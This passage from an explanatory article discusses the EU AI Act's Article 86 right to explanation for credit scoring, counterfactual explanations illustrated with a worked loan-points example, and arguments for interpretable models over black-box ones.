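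Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. It covers only "high-risk" systems, which, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. According to European Commission slides in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a postponement of this kind leaves Article 86 without practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk in the meantime.

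Even then, the Act will cover private companies' existing systems only if their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### "With 3,000 more in income"

The Court also suggested a simple form of explanation. It said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €3,000 more in income you would have been accepted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed generating such statements by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

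minimise d(x, x′) such that the model approves x′

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed version and d measures the size of the change. The bank can give a true statement of this kind just by running its model on altered data, without revealing how the model works. It should not rely on a language model's own account of what would change its decision, since Mayne and colleagues found that models often get the smallest sufficient change wrong.

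Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of annual income, subtracts five for each recorded missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 30 points. One applicant has an annual income of €32,000 and one recorded missed payment.

| | Income | Missed payments | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on record | €32,000 | 1 | 27 | Refused |
| Higher income | €35,000 | 1 | 30 | Approved |
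| No missed payment | €32,000 | 0 | 32 | Approved |

Either change would reverse the refusal, so the bank could truthfully mention either. An applicant living on a fixed pension can't act on the statement about income. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, that statement also leaves out the error the applicant could correct to get the loan. The statement about income would still be true if the bank had deducted the five points because of the applicant's sex.

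The bank may leave out a reason without meaning to. Measured in percentages, the change in income is about 9% and the change in missed payments is 100%, so a program that reports only the smallest change will leave out the missed payment. But a bank that wanted to hide an awkward reason could choose a measure that had this effect. The explanation would be true but incomplete, so testing it on the model would confirm it.

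A statement about income alone would probably not satisfy the Court's ruling, which also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. CK could also find a wrong entry by using her separate right to see her data, but this would not show her how much the entry had affected the decision.

Listing several counterfactuals would help, but some changes are harder to make than they look. A counterfactual changes only the income, but the applicant might have to change jobs to earn more, and a model that gives lower scores to people with new jobs could then refuse them again. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) makes this point and adds that such advice assumes the model will stay the same. If the bank raises its cut-off to 33 points while the applicant is finding the extra €3,000, they will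 still be refused, even though the advice was correct when they received it.

### Models simple enough to read

The points system in the example needs no separate explanation. An applicant who could see it would know how many points they lost for the missed payment, and could work out every change that would lead to approval. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment should use models like this. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

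Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or the number of previous offences. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

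More recent evidence partly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models mostly add up a separate curve for each feature. If a bank used a purely additive model, each factor's Shapley score would equal the effect of changing that factor alone. The two columns in the table of credit factors would then be identical, and the question Shanklin and colleagues leave open would not arise.

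Complex models have also improved, however. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, report that a large neural network called TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. A lender would still have to measure on its own data how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. Even a small loss could matter to applicants. If a complex model is right half a percentage point more often, it makes 500 more correct decisions for every 100,000 applications, and some of those would be loans to people whom the readable model would have refused.

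Someone can read a model without knowing what justifies its rules. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children was readable but left out the medical reason. An applicant who can see that a missed payment lowers their score by five points still doesn't know why it should be five and not two, but they can ask the bank to defend the number. They can do this only if the bank shows them the model, and a company can keep even a simple formula secret.

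For scans, photographs and free text, nobody has found a short list of rules about individual pixels or words that performs nearly as well as a large network. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples and show the user the match. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, these networks have to pass the same tests of faithfulness as any other, because what they treat as similar may not look similar to a person.

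Lenders could face this problem if they used language models to read applicants' bank statements. A bank could have the model extract facts, such as the number of missed rent payments, and feed them into a points system. The applicant could then check each fact against the statement and each point against the rules. They still wouldn't know why the model had counted a payment as missed, but they could prove that they had paid.
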